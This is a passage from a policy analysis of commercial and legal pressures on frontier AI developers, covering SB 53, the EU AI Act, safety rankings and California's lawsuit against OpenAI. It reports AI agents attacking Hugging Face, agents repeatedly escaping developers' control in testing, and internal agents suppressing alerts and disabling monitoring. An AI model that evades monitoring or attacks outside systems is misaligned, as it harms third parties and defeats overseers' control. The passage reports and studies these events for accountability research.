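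The attack became public early in the third quarter. OpenAI's revenue nevertheless grew by 50% between the second and third quarters, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. OpenAI also told Fortune that its annualised revenue from businesses (a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year) doubled in the third quarter, as Forlini reports in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (2026). METR and Redwood published their investigation on August 26. Over the four weeks from August 27, OpenAI's annualised revenue rose by an estimated 13.4%, according to *TickerTrends Tracked a Slowdown in OpenAI's ARR Growth* (2026).

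Revenue might have grown even faster without the attack, so these figures don't prove that it cost OpenAI nothing. The attack may also have shown potential customers how good OpenAI's models are at hacking, and the company names cybersecurity products among its growing businesses. But if many customers left over the attack, new spending more than made up for the lost revenue.

A disappointing product seems to have hurt OpenAI more. By the end of November, its annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, roughly 20% below the company's target, and insiders largely blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reports that the new model accounted for 5.9% of customers' spending on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage.

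The timing doesn't fully fit that explanation. GPT-6.2 came out on November 17, but TickerTrends estimates that growth had already slowed to almost nothing by early October. Something else must have contributed, and competition from Anthropic and Google is an obvious candidate. The slowdown also overlapped with OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers on October 9. Forlini and Landymore describe competition and customers' complaints about the product, but neither mentions a customer who left over safety.

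Earlier survey evidence also suggests that businesses choose models mainly for performance. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm and investor in Anthropic, reported in its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* that only 11% of the companies it surveyed had changed supplier in the past year, while most had upgraded to a newer model from their existing supplier. Asking buyers whether a safety framework or an incident had ever changed a purchase would be a more direct test.

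### Investors

Investors could demand a lower share price or refuse to invest, but only if they believed that a safety failure could reduce the company's profits. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* lists several ways a failure could do so, including legal liability, tighter regulation, slower deployments and a loss of business customers' trust.

In its October 2026 filing for a share offering that November, Anthropic gave investors an unusually full account of such risks. Risk factors took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). They ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The risks ranged from human extinction to damage to the reputation of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario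 Amodei (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

The length of these warnings is weak evidence that investors care about safety. A company going public has to disclose material risks and can be sued for leaving one out, so its lawyers have good reason to include every risk they can. Less than a month before the offering, METR publicly called part of Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate". Despite this criticism and the warnings, Anthropic raised $81 billion, and by December 4 its shares were trading 45% above the offer price.

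Investors may have read all this and concluded that the likely profits outweighed the risks. They may even have valued Anthropic's reputation for safety. Nobody can tell from the share price which explanation is right. Economists would normally look for an unusual price movement on the day safety news came out, as they did for polluting factories. But Anthropic's shares have traded for only a few weeks, and OpenAI is still private. OpenAI has struggled to raise money, cutting the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, but slow growth and heavy spending are the likely reasons, according to reports.

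Anthropic also warned investors that a serious incident at another developer could hurt its business. If so, some of the harm from one company's carelessness falls on other developers, even careful ones. This weakens each company's incentive to avoid incidents, though it gives careful companies a reason to want rules that bind their rivals.

### Insurers

Insurers could in principle price safety more precisely than anyone else. They can demand confidential information before covering a developer, then charge a careless one more or refuse to cover it. But they need to estimate how likely a claim is, and they have almost no past claims for catastrophic AI risks to learn from.

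In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from policies they sell to businesses. A blanket exclusion gives a developer no reward for being safer than its rivals. In October the newspaper had reported that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, although one source said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of SB 53's $1 billion damage threshold for a catastrophic event. The terms of such policies are private, so outsiders can't tell whether a better safety framework lowers a developer's premium.

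### Employees

Employees see more of what happens inside a company than any outsider, and skilled AI researchers are hard to replace. OpenAI's employees showed how much power this gives them in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. But they used that power to reinstate Altman after the board had said it could no longer trust him to be candid with it.

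Researchers sometimes choose an employer for its safety reputation. The State of AI describes one, named Coxon, who joined Anthropic in 2026 for that reason and later resigned. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were pushing ahead. If others feel the same, they may join a company for its safety reputation and leave when it doesn't live up to it.

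The best figures on staff movements come from the venture capital firm SignalFire, whose *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) estimated that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to leave Anthropic for OpenAI. Safety may partly explain this, but Anthropic was also growing fast, and its employees could expect their shares to gain value. Exit interviews or anonymous surveys could help separate these motives.

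### The AI Safety Index

A published ranking could save all these groups the work of reading the documents. The best-known one is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, whose latest edition came out in July 2026. It covers 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The institute's staff gathered public evidence and sent each company a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. A company's overall score is the average of its grades in the six areas, on the American scale where an A is worth 4 points.

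| Company | Summer 2026 grade | Score | Previous grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded |

The institute couldn't verify what companies said about themselves, so the index partly measures how much they disclose. The institute also campaigns on AI risk, and two of the index's indicators favour companies that cooperate with its work. One rewards answering the survey, and the other rewards endorsing a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on superintelligence until it is proven safe. A sceptical customer might reasonably discount the grades a little, though these are only two of 37 indicators.

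There is no good evidence that a low grade has lost any company business. OpenAI's revenue rose by half in the same quarter that its grade fell. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) presented the results to business readers as a reason to ask questions about suppliers, but noted that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs.

Anthropic had a higher grade than OpenAI and earned about 1.7 times as much revenue in that quarter, according to Huxiu. This could be because safety attracts customers, because successful companies can afford more safety researchers, or because the skills that make a model useful also help a company test it. Comparing changes in grades with later changes in revenue would be more informative, but nine companies and a few editions are too few for a reliable answer.

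### Do developers compete on safety?

Anthropic has long argued that developers can push each other towards safer practice, which it calls a "race to the top". Amodei described how this could work in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. A company that adopts a good practice attracts talented people, so its rivals copy the practice to avoid losing recruits. The first company loses its advantage, but the whole industry becomes safer.

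The Pentagon dispute is the best recent evidence for the first half of this argument. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reads Claude's sudden popularity as a sign that Anthropic's mission and commercial interests may align. The second half didn't hold, because OpenAI took the deal instead of copying Anthropic's refusal. On military use, competition moved the industry away from its earlier limits. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026.

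Developers have a stronger reason to compete on preventing problems for their own customers, such as agents deleting a company's files, than on preventing strangers from misusing their models.

### Can disclosure speed up the race?

Disclosure could also make competition more dangerous, because a developer that learns how close its rivals are may take fewer precautions to stay ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with several teams racing to build a transformative AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of precaution, *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

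A team gets 1 point if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 after a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader takes precautions *s* and enmity between the teams is *e*, the other team can expect *s*(1 − *e*) points by letting the leader win. To overtake, it must cut its precautions to just below *s* − *d*, which is also its expected score if it wins. The leader can therefore take precautions only up to *d*/*e* before the other team does better by overtaking. With a lead of 0.3, that limit is 0.6 if enmity is 0.5 and 0.3 if enmity is 1.

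Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. But developers already know a good deal about their own AI models, so disclosure mainly adds information about rivals. The table gives the chance of disaster in three two-team versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model, calculated from the model's equations. "Skill range" is the largest possible gap in capability, where 1 is the advantage a team gains by dropping all its precautions.

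| Enmity | Skill range | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Learning a rival's capability raises the danger in the first version, makes no difference in the second and lowers it in the third. When enmity is lower, a team that can see it is behind may prefer to let its rival win safely, and the leader can take more care. In the model, whether publishing capabilities makes a race more dangerous therefore depends on how much each company minds losing and how much it could gain by cutting corners.

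The model's key assumption is that the first team to finish wins everything, so only the winner's precautions matter. So far, several frontier developers have stayed close together, and a company in third place can also cause an accident. The assumption would be more realistic if AI began to improve itself so quickly that a small lead became permanent.

### Keeping a safeguard because rivals keep it

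The teams in that model see each other's capabilities but not each other's precautions. Davies and Bearman argue that seeing precautions could help. Their example is an AI model's chain of thought, its written reasoning. A developer might make a model more capable or efficient by letting it do more of its reasoning internally, where nobody can read it. Most frontier developers seem to think readable reasoning is worth preserving, but each may hesitate to give up those gains without knowing that its competitors will too. If they all disclosed how readable their models' reasoning was, each would have some assurance about the others.

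A hypothetical example shows when disclosure could change a developer's decision. Suppose two developers each get 4 points if both keep their models' reasoning readable and 2 if neither does. If only one keeps this safeguard, it falls behind and gets 0, while the other gets 3. A developer that thinks its rival will keep the safeguard with probability *p* can expect 4*p* points from keeping it and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from dropping it, so it does better by keeping it only if *p* is above two-thirds. If disclosure raised *p* from 50% to 90%, the developer would have reason to keep the safeguard instead of dropping it.

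If a developer got 5 points instead of 3 for dropping the safeguard while its rival kept it, the two would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and disclosure wouldn't help. Even with 3 points, disclosure helps only if it suggests that the rival is keeping the safeguard. A developer that learns its rival has probably dropped the safeguard has less reason to keep its own.

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. The disclosure drew critical press coverage and questions from a US senator, but OpenAI released the model anyway, and its revenue rose that month. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure alone may not be enough to preserve readable reasoning. The disclosure also undermined assurance among OpenAI's rivals, who learned that a leading competitor had accepted a weaker safeguard.

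Google DeepMind then reported in October that its newest model was harder to monitor than its predecessors, though still legible. This is weak evidence that the company was following OpenAI, because it had probably made the main design choices months earlier.

Assurance also requires information that rivals can compare and believe. Davies and Bearman found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each fully disclosed only one of the five indicators, which was how much reading a model's reasoning helps a monitor catch bad behaviour. The companies only partly disclosed the other four, which include outside access to the raw reasoning and to details of the model's design. Without that access, a competitor can't easily tell whether a model still needs to write its reasoning down. News reports suggested that GPT-6 Astra's design lets it do more reasoning internally, but OpenAI has not categorically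 confirmed this.

Some developers say their choices depend on what their rivals do. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if other leading companies in several countries stop at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. Neither has committed to going first, and they haven't defined what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

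## Do authorities act when a developer breaks its word?

If criticism alone does a developer little harm, much depends on the law. SB 53 turns a developer's safety framework into an enforceable promise, but only the California Attorney General can sue for the penalty. A watchdog group or rival that spots a breach can only complain. By early December 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta had not announced a penalty under SB 53, though he had sued OpenAI under much older laws.

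### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards at that level, meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. Within days, the Midas Project complained that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

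OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It cited the system card published with the model, according to which the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently over long periods). OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

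The Midas Project and OpenAI therefore disagree about what the framework requires as well as about the model. The Midas Project argues that a "high" cyber rating is enough to trigger the safeguards, so OpenAI broke its framework regardless of how autonomous the model was. OpenAI argues that the safeguards also depend on a finding of long-range autonomy, which it never made.

OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied instead on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its internal Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI therefore couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, especially since a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone. OpenAI was required to have the safeguards if developers must keep them in place until they have ruled autonomy out. But if the requirement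 applies only after a developer has established autonomy, a company without a good test may never have to meet it.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state" but wouldn't confirm or deny any investigation. It appears to have announced nothing about the complaint since. This is only weak evidence of inaction, because the office could be investigating privately. But California normally gives the state only one year to sue for a penalty created by statute, so unless an exception applies, the deadline may pass in February 2027.

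In July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, safety experts again questioned whether the company had followed the same safeguard (Fortune, 2026). The attack involved later models, so it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous in February. But hundreds of agents kept up the attack for two and a half days, which looks a lot like the combination of hacking skill and autonomy that OpenAI had said would trigger the safeguards. OpenAI's narrower reading would help it less in this case.

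The first steps toward enforcement worked fairly well in this case. OpenAI had published a rule specific enough for people to debate whether the company had broken it, and outsiders found a possible breach by comparing public documents, without a leak or an accident. The process seems to have stalled at the next step, where an official has to act. In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was still "unclear" whether anyone was complying with SB 53, according to Mission Local.

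### What the Attorney General would have to prove

Courts tend to read laws that impose penalties narrowly, so a judge might hesitate to fine a company for choosing one of two reasonable readings of its own safety framework. But when parties to a contract disagree about an ambiguous term, courts often read it against whoever wrote it. Either approach could apply to a safety framework, because the state enforces it with fines and the company writes it. No court has yet decided which one fits.

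SB 53's good-faith exemption covers misleading statements but not the separate duty to follow the framework. So a developer that honestly misread its own rule would still have broken it, although the penalty depends on how severe the violation is.

The developer also chooses the standard. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, counts harm as "severe" only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. An accident that killed 500 people would far exceed SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe but would not count as severe harm under the framework. OpenAI says its safeguards also address many smaller risks, but a prosecutor enforcing a commitment about severe harm would have to use OpenAI's definition.

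Developers can also rewrite the promise. A revision doesn't erase an earlier breach, but the new text governs the next model. In February, OpenAI offered its clarification in a system card rather than a revised framework. If the clarification narrowed the commitment, it was arguably a material modification that OpenAI had to justify publicly, but OpenAI had no such duty if it only explained what the framework had always meant. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that OpenAI had neither admitted a breach nor updated its plan before the release. He wrote that he had read the documents and "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

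When developers weaken a commitment, they often leave the change out of their changelogs, so a prosecutor might also need to work out which version of the safety framework applied on the day of a release.

### Can vagueness itself be misleading?

SB 53 bans misleading statements, however, so a company can't safely make a strong-sounding promise and then rely on a qualification that readers couldn't see. Suppose a developer tells the public that it applies extra safeguards to every high-risk model, but its staff have privately agreed on a much narrower meaning of "high-risk". The Attorney General could argue that the statement misled people even if the developer never broke the framework as its staff understood it.

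This argument is strongest against a firm promise with a hidden exception and does little against a developer that promises almost nothing. "We may consider additional safeguards" is vague but true, and a reader who takes it for a commitment is mostly responsible for the mistake. A developer could also defend an unclear statement as made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, OpenAI could add that it published its interpretation when it released the model, so it wasn't hiding anything by then.

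Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called a breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 asks for so little. A company only has to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". His point is fair, but because companies choose their own plans, the easiest way for a company's lawyers to avoid the next complaint is to choose a plan with fewer promises.

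### What a breach would cost

SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $1 million about every eight minutes. The table makes the same comparison for other laws.

| Law | Maximum fine | Anthropic's income over |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Under 8 minutes |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Under 8 minutes; about 23 minutes |
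| California, Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | About 1 second |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | About 11 days, if revenue stayed level |

In the simplest economic model of deterrence, which goes back to Gary Becker's work in 1968, a company compares what it gains by breaking a rule with the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it:

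chance of paying × fine > gain from the breach

The chance that a developer pays a fine is the product of several chances. If outsiders detect half of all breaches, and the Attorney General sues over 40% of those and wins half the suits, the chance is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. The expected fine for one violation is then 10% of $1 million, or $100,000.

If applying a promised safeguard would delay a release by two weeks, and the new model would raise revenue by 1%, a company of Anthropic's size would gain about $26 million by skipping the safeguard. Expected fines would match that gain only after about 260 violations. Even if the company were certain to be fined, a single $1 million penalty would offset only about 4% of the gain.

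These inputs are invented, and revenue isn't profit. But a single fine, even if certain, would outweigh the gain only if costs took up more than about 96% of the extra revenue, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact figures. It depends more on how courts count violations, which SB 53 doesn't specify. If each day of a release counted as a separate violation, two weeks of non-compliance could cost $14 million. Nolan writes that penalties could run into millions of dollars depending on how serious the breach is and how long it lasts.

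The EU's maximum fine is much larger. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, a full year's revenue would be $68 billion and the maximum fine about $2 billion. A 1.3% chance of paying that would outweigh the $26 million gain. But the AI Act bases the maximum on the previous financial year's revenue, and revenue in this industry grows fast. If a company's annual revenue had grown tenfold to $68 billion since then, the maximum would be about $200 million, or roughly one day's revenue, and the chance would have to be about 13%. Regulators also seldom impose the maximum. The Irish data protection authority's €1.2 billion fine against Meta in 2023, under the EU's privacy law, was about 1% of Meta's annual revenue, although the law allowed 4%.

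A company sued under SB 53 can be fined, but it also has to hand over documents, its executives may have to testify, and investors would learn from a judgment against it that it broke its word on safety. These other consequences probably deter companies more than the fine does, but they arise only if the Attorney General sues.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

By early September 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack. At the end of the month he served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). Other states were pressing OpenAI as well. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney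 General's Office, describes a coalition of 15.

California Attorney General Bonta sued on November 16. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws on its first page, and neither is SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The other allows public officials to stop a public nuisance, meaning something that endangers or interferes with the community at large. SB 53 could still play a part in the case, because the ban on "unlawful" practices lets the state prove unfair competition by showing a breach of almost any other statute.

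The complaint comes close to accusing OpenAI of breaking its word. It alleges that the company repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, and that these assurances were misleading because OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". SB 53 was meant to address this kind of gap between what a developer promises and what it does.

The older laws have practical advantages over SB 53. They don't require a model above a computing threshold, and they apply whether or not the attack met SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. They also let a judge order a company to change how it works, while SB 53 provides only for a fine. The Unfair Competition Law allows only $2,500 per violation, but courts may count each misleading communication separately, so penalties can add up. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302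 million in penalties calculated this way against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh.

Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he objects to, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. This would reduce what a company can gain from such practices, but it deters a company only if it expects to be caught nearly every time. In the earlier example, a company that had to hand over its $26 million gain and pay a $1 million fine if caught would still profit on average unless its chance of being caught was above 96%.

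OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack. The first point has some merit, because METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, CyberScoop). That may make it harder to show that OpenAI fell below its industry's standard, but it doesn't affect whether OpenAI's assurances were misleading.

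The investigation has already produced information that no disclosure law did. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. However, the complaint alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and that it answered the subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the allegations are accurate, even formal subpoenas gave California little information beyond what was already public.

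Bonta also uses OpenAI's own publications against it. He cites its October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research report that found more capable models are harder to supervise. Disclosure is meant to make this possible, but citing the reports this way may also lead other developers to publish less, since a company that had kept quiet would have given him less to quote. SB 53 wouldn't necessarily have required either report.

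The lawsuit came four months after the attack. Ten months after the Midas Project's complaint, there was still no public result. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but the difference is easy to explain. The attack had a victim and worldwide news coverage, while the complaint was about a safeguard that may have been missing from a model that hadn't visibly hurt anyone. A law against breaking safety promises is most useful in cases like the complaint, when authorities can still act before anyone is harmed.

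Bonta has another source of influence over OpenAI because it began as a charity, and state attorneys general oversee charities. When the company restructured in October 2025, he negotiated concessions, including that "safety will be prioritized", according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Most other frontier developers did not begin as charities.

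### The AI Office since August 2026

The European Commission can fine a provider that breaches its duties under Article 55 of the AI Act, even if the provider has followed its own framework. Those duties apply whatever the framework contains, so a provider can't escape them by rewriting it.

The AI Office's first known step was to send information requests in August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* contrasts OpenAI's report to the office about the Hugging Face attack with the apparent weakness of American state laws. The Commission appears to have announced no fines or formal proceedings against providers of general-purpose models by early December. However, four months is a short time, and early exchanges with providers are usually confidential.

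A request for information carries more weight in Europe than a subpoena seems to have carried in California. A provider that ignores one, or gives incomplete or misleading information, risks the same maximum fine, 3% of turnover, as one that breaks its main duties. Unlike SB 53, the AI Act also lets the Commission make a commitment binding when a provider under scrutiny offers to take particular steps against a systemic risk. The provider can't then revise that commitment alone.

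The main doubts are whether the AI Office has enough staff and can act quickly enough. When the Commission set up the office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, but they also promote research and innovation and help coordinate the rest of the AI Act. The Irish case against Meta took nearly three years from the opening of the inquiry to the fine. If an AI case took as long, the model would be several generations old by the end. The office could order a company to restrict a model sooner, but it would need enough evidence to defend the order in court against a company with far more engineers.

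### Can the laws themselves be overturned?

A developer deciding whether to take SB 53 seriously also has to consider whether the law will last. Congress could pre-empt it by passing a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. In November 2025 members of Congress tried to add such a provision to the annual defence bill, and 36 state attorneys general opposed it, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Congress left the provision out of the bill.

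In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 stays in force unless Congress overrides it or a court blocks it. By mid-November 2026 neither seemed to have happened. A comprehensive federal AI bill backed by OpenAI and Anthropic was before Congress but had not passed, according to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*.

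A federal law that pre-empts state laws could keep developers at least as accountable if it set an actual safety standard and gave a specialist agency the power to enforce it. Congressman Ro Khanna, who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he still thinks federal regulation is better and wants a new federal institute to do it. But a federal law could also override state laws and put little in their place. Even the possibility weakens enforcement somewhat, because a company may delay a case in the hope that the state law it is accused of breaking will be overridden.

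The other threat comes from the First Amendment, which also limits the government's power to make people speak. Trump's order singles out state laws with disclosure requirements that might violate the amendment. Under a 1985 Supreme Court decision, a state can fairly easily require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what it sells. Courts are stricter about requirements that go beyond that. In 2015 a federal appeals court struck down part of the conflict minerals rule because it made companies state that their products had not been found conflict-free, which the judges considered more than a neutral fact. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California blocked parts of a state law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation.

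Much of the disclosure SB 53 requires is closer to the permitted kind. Release dates and summaries of test results are facts about a product. A company's account of how it handles catastrophic risk is easier to challenge, because people disagree about how large that risk is. But the company describes its own practices in terms it chooses, which makes SB 53 easier to defend than the social media law. No developer appears to have challenged SB 53 on these grounds.

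The closest current case is about a different California law, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. xAI sued over it in December 2025, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The case, *X.AI v. Bonta*, is now on appeal. The Open Markets Institute, which supports California, thinks the outcome could influence transparency laws across the country.

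xAI argues partly that the law takes its trade secrets in breach of the Fifth Amendment, which protects private property. LawAI points out that this depends on how much detail the law really requires. OpenAI and Anthropic have already posted disclosures that appear high-level and general. If the Attorney General accepts these as sufficient, xAI will find it much harder to show that complying would force it to reveal a secret.

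SB 53 is better protected against the same argument because it lets developers redact trade secrets. If California amended the law to require more specific promises and test results, the law would be easier to enforce, but developers would also have more grounds to challenge it. Having developers send the most sensitive details to a state agency in confidence, as the EU has them do with its AI Office, would avoid some of that conflict.

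## Do developers change what they do, or what they promise?

Developers under pressure can make their models safer or rewrite their documents to promise less, and since 2025 they have done both. They have responded to the new laws mostly by producing documents, while the clearest changes in how they train and test their models came after something had gone wrong.

### What changed, and the likeliest causes

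The largest wave of new safety frameworks came before any of the state laws. According to the dates in Zhu's collection, seven of the twelve developers with a framework published their first one between February 3 and 17, 2025: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and xAI. Companies had pledged at the Seoul summit to publish frameworks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on February 10. That deadline explains the wave better than SB 53 does, because the bill didn't yet require developers to publish a framework.

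SB 53 doesn't seem to have increased the number of developers with safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which predates Anthropic's February 2026 revision, lists the same twelve developers as Zhu's collection, which runs to July 2026. A large increase was unlikely. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in 2025, it wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed.

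SB 53 led developers to produce a second set of documents. In December 2025 Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). On December 30, two days before the law took effect, xAI reissued its framework under a title that matches the term used in the law. Zhu found nine material changes in that version. Five added commitments, three strengthened existing ones and only one weakened them. xAI loosened far more in its next revision, six months later. On May 28, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document for its legal duties.

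The law may also have led developers to publish more transparency reports on time. According to the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, Google DeepMind published no safety report on its flagship model for weeks after releasing it in spring 2025, and the first report had little detail. That delay would now be illegal for a model above California's computing threshold. Counting late reports before and after January 2026 would be an easy way to test the law's effect, but nobody appears to have done it.

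Developers mostly change their practices for reasons other than these laws. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026).

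| Change | Date | Likeliest cause | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven developers' first frameworks | February 2025 | Pledge to governments | Documents |
| Anthropic's stronger safeguards against chemical and biological misuse | May 2025 | Its own framework | Practice |
| Compliance documents from Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI | December 2025 to May 2026 | Legal duty | Documents |
| Microsoft discusses changes to its framework every 12 months instead of every 6 | February 2026 | Legal duty, by its own account | Promise, weaker |
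| Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | February 2026 | Its own plans and competition | Promises, mostly weaker |
| OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning | August 2026 | Incident | Practice |
| Anthropic suspends live internet access in internal evaluations | October 2026 | Incident | Practice |
| OpenAI's wider monitoring | By October 2026 | Incident and outside criticism | Practice |

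METR's findings and the Hugging Face attack both gave OpenAI a reason to widen its monitoring, and in August the company was already asking California to make such monitoring compulsory. It is hard to tell which reason mattered more, because nobody has published the internal records that could show this.

### Tracing two of the changes

Process tracing can show more about OpenAI's compliance document and Anthropic's suspension of internet access.

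OpenAI's compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, shows two signs that the law caused OpenAI to write it. First, its definition of severe harm is closer to the law's than to the company's own. It includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which is close to SB 53's definition of a catastrophe, whereas OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework sets the line at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. Second, it has a section on harmful manipulation, a risk that the EU's Code of Practice obliges signatories to cover. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and defines no tiers for it, although it defines three for each of the other risks. The company would probably have written more about manipulation if it had its own reasons to cover it.

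Anthropic added "nascent" tiers for the same risk to its compliance document in March 2026. Two rivals are unlikely to have picked the same unfinished subject by chance, so it is more likely that both were responding to the European code. The timing also suggests this, because OpenAI's document came out almost five months after SB 53 took effect but only two months before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers.

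The mandates almost certainly led OpenAI to produce the framework. There is much less evidence that they changed what the company does, since it describes the framework as a record of its "current technical and organizational processes".

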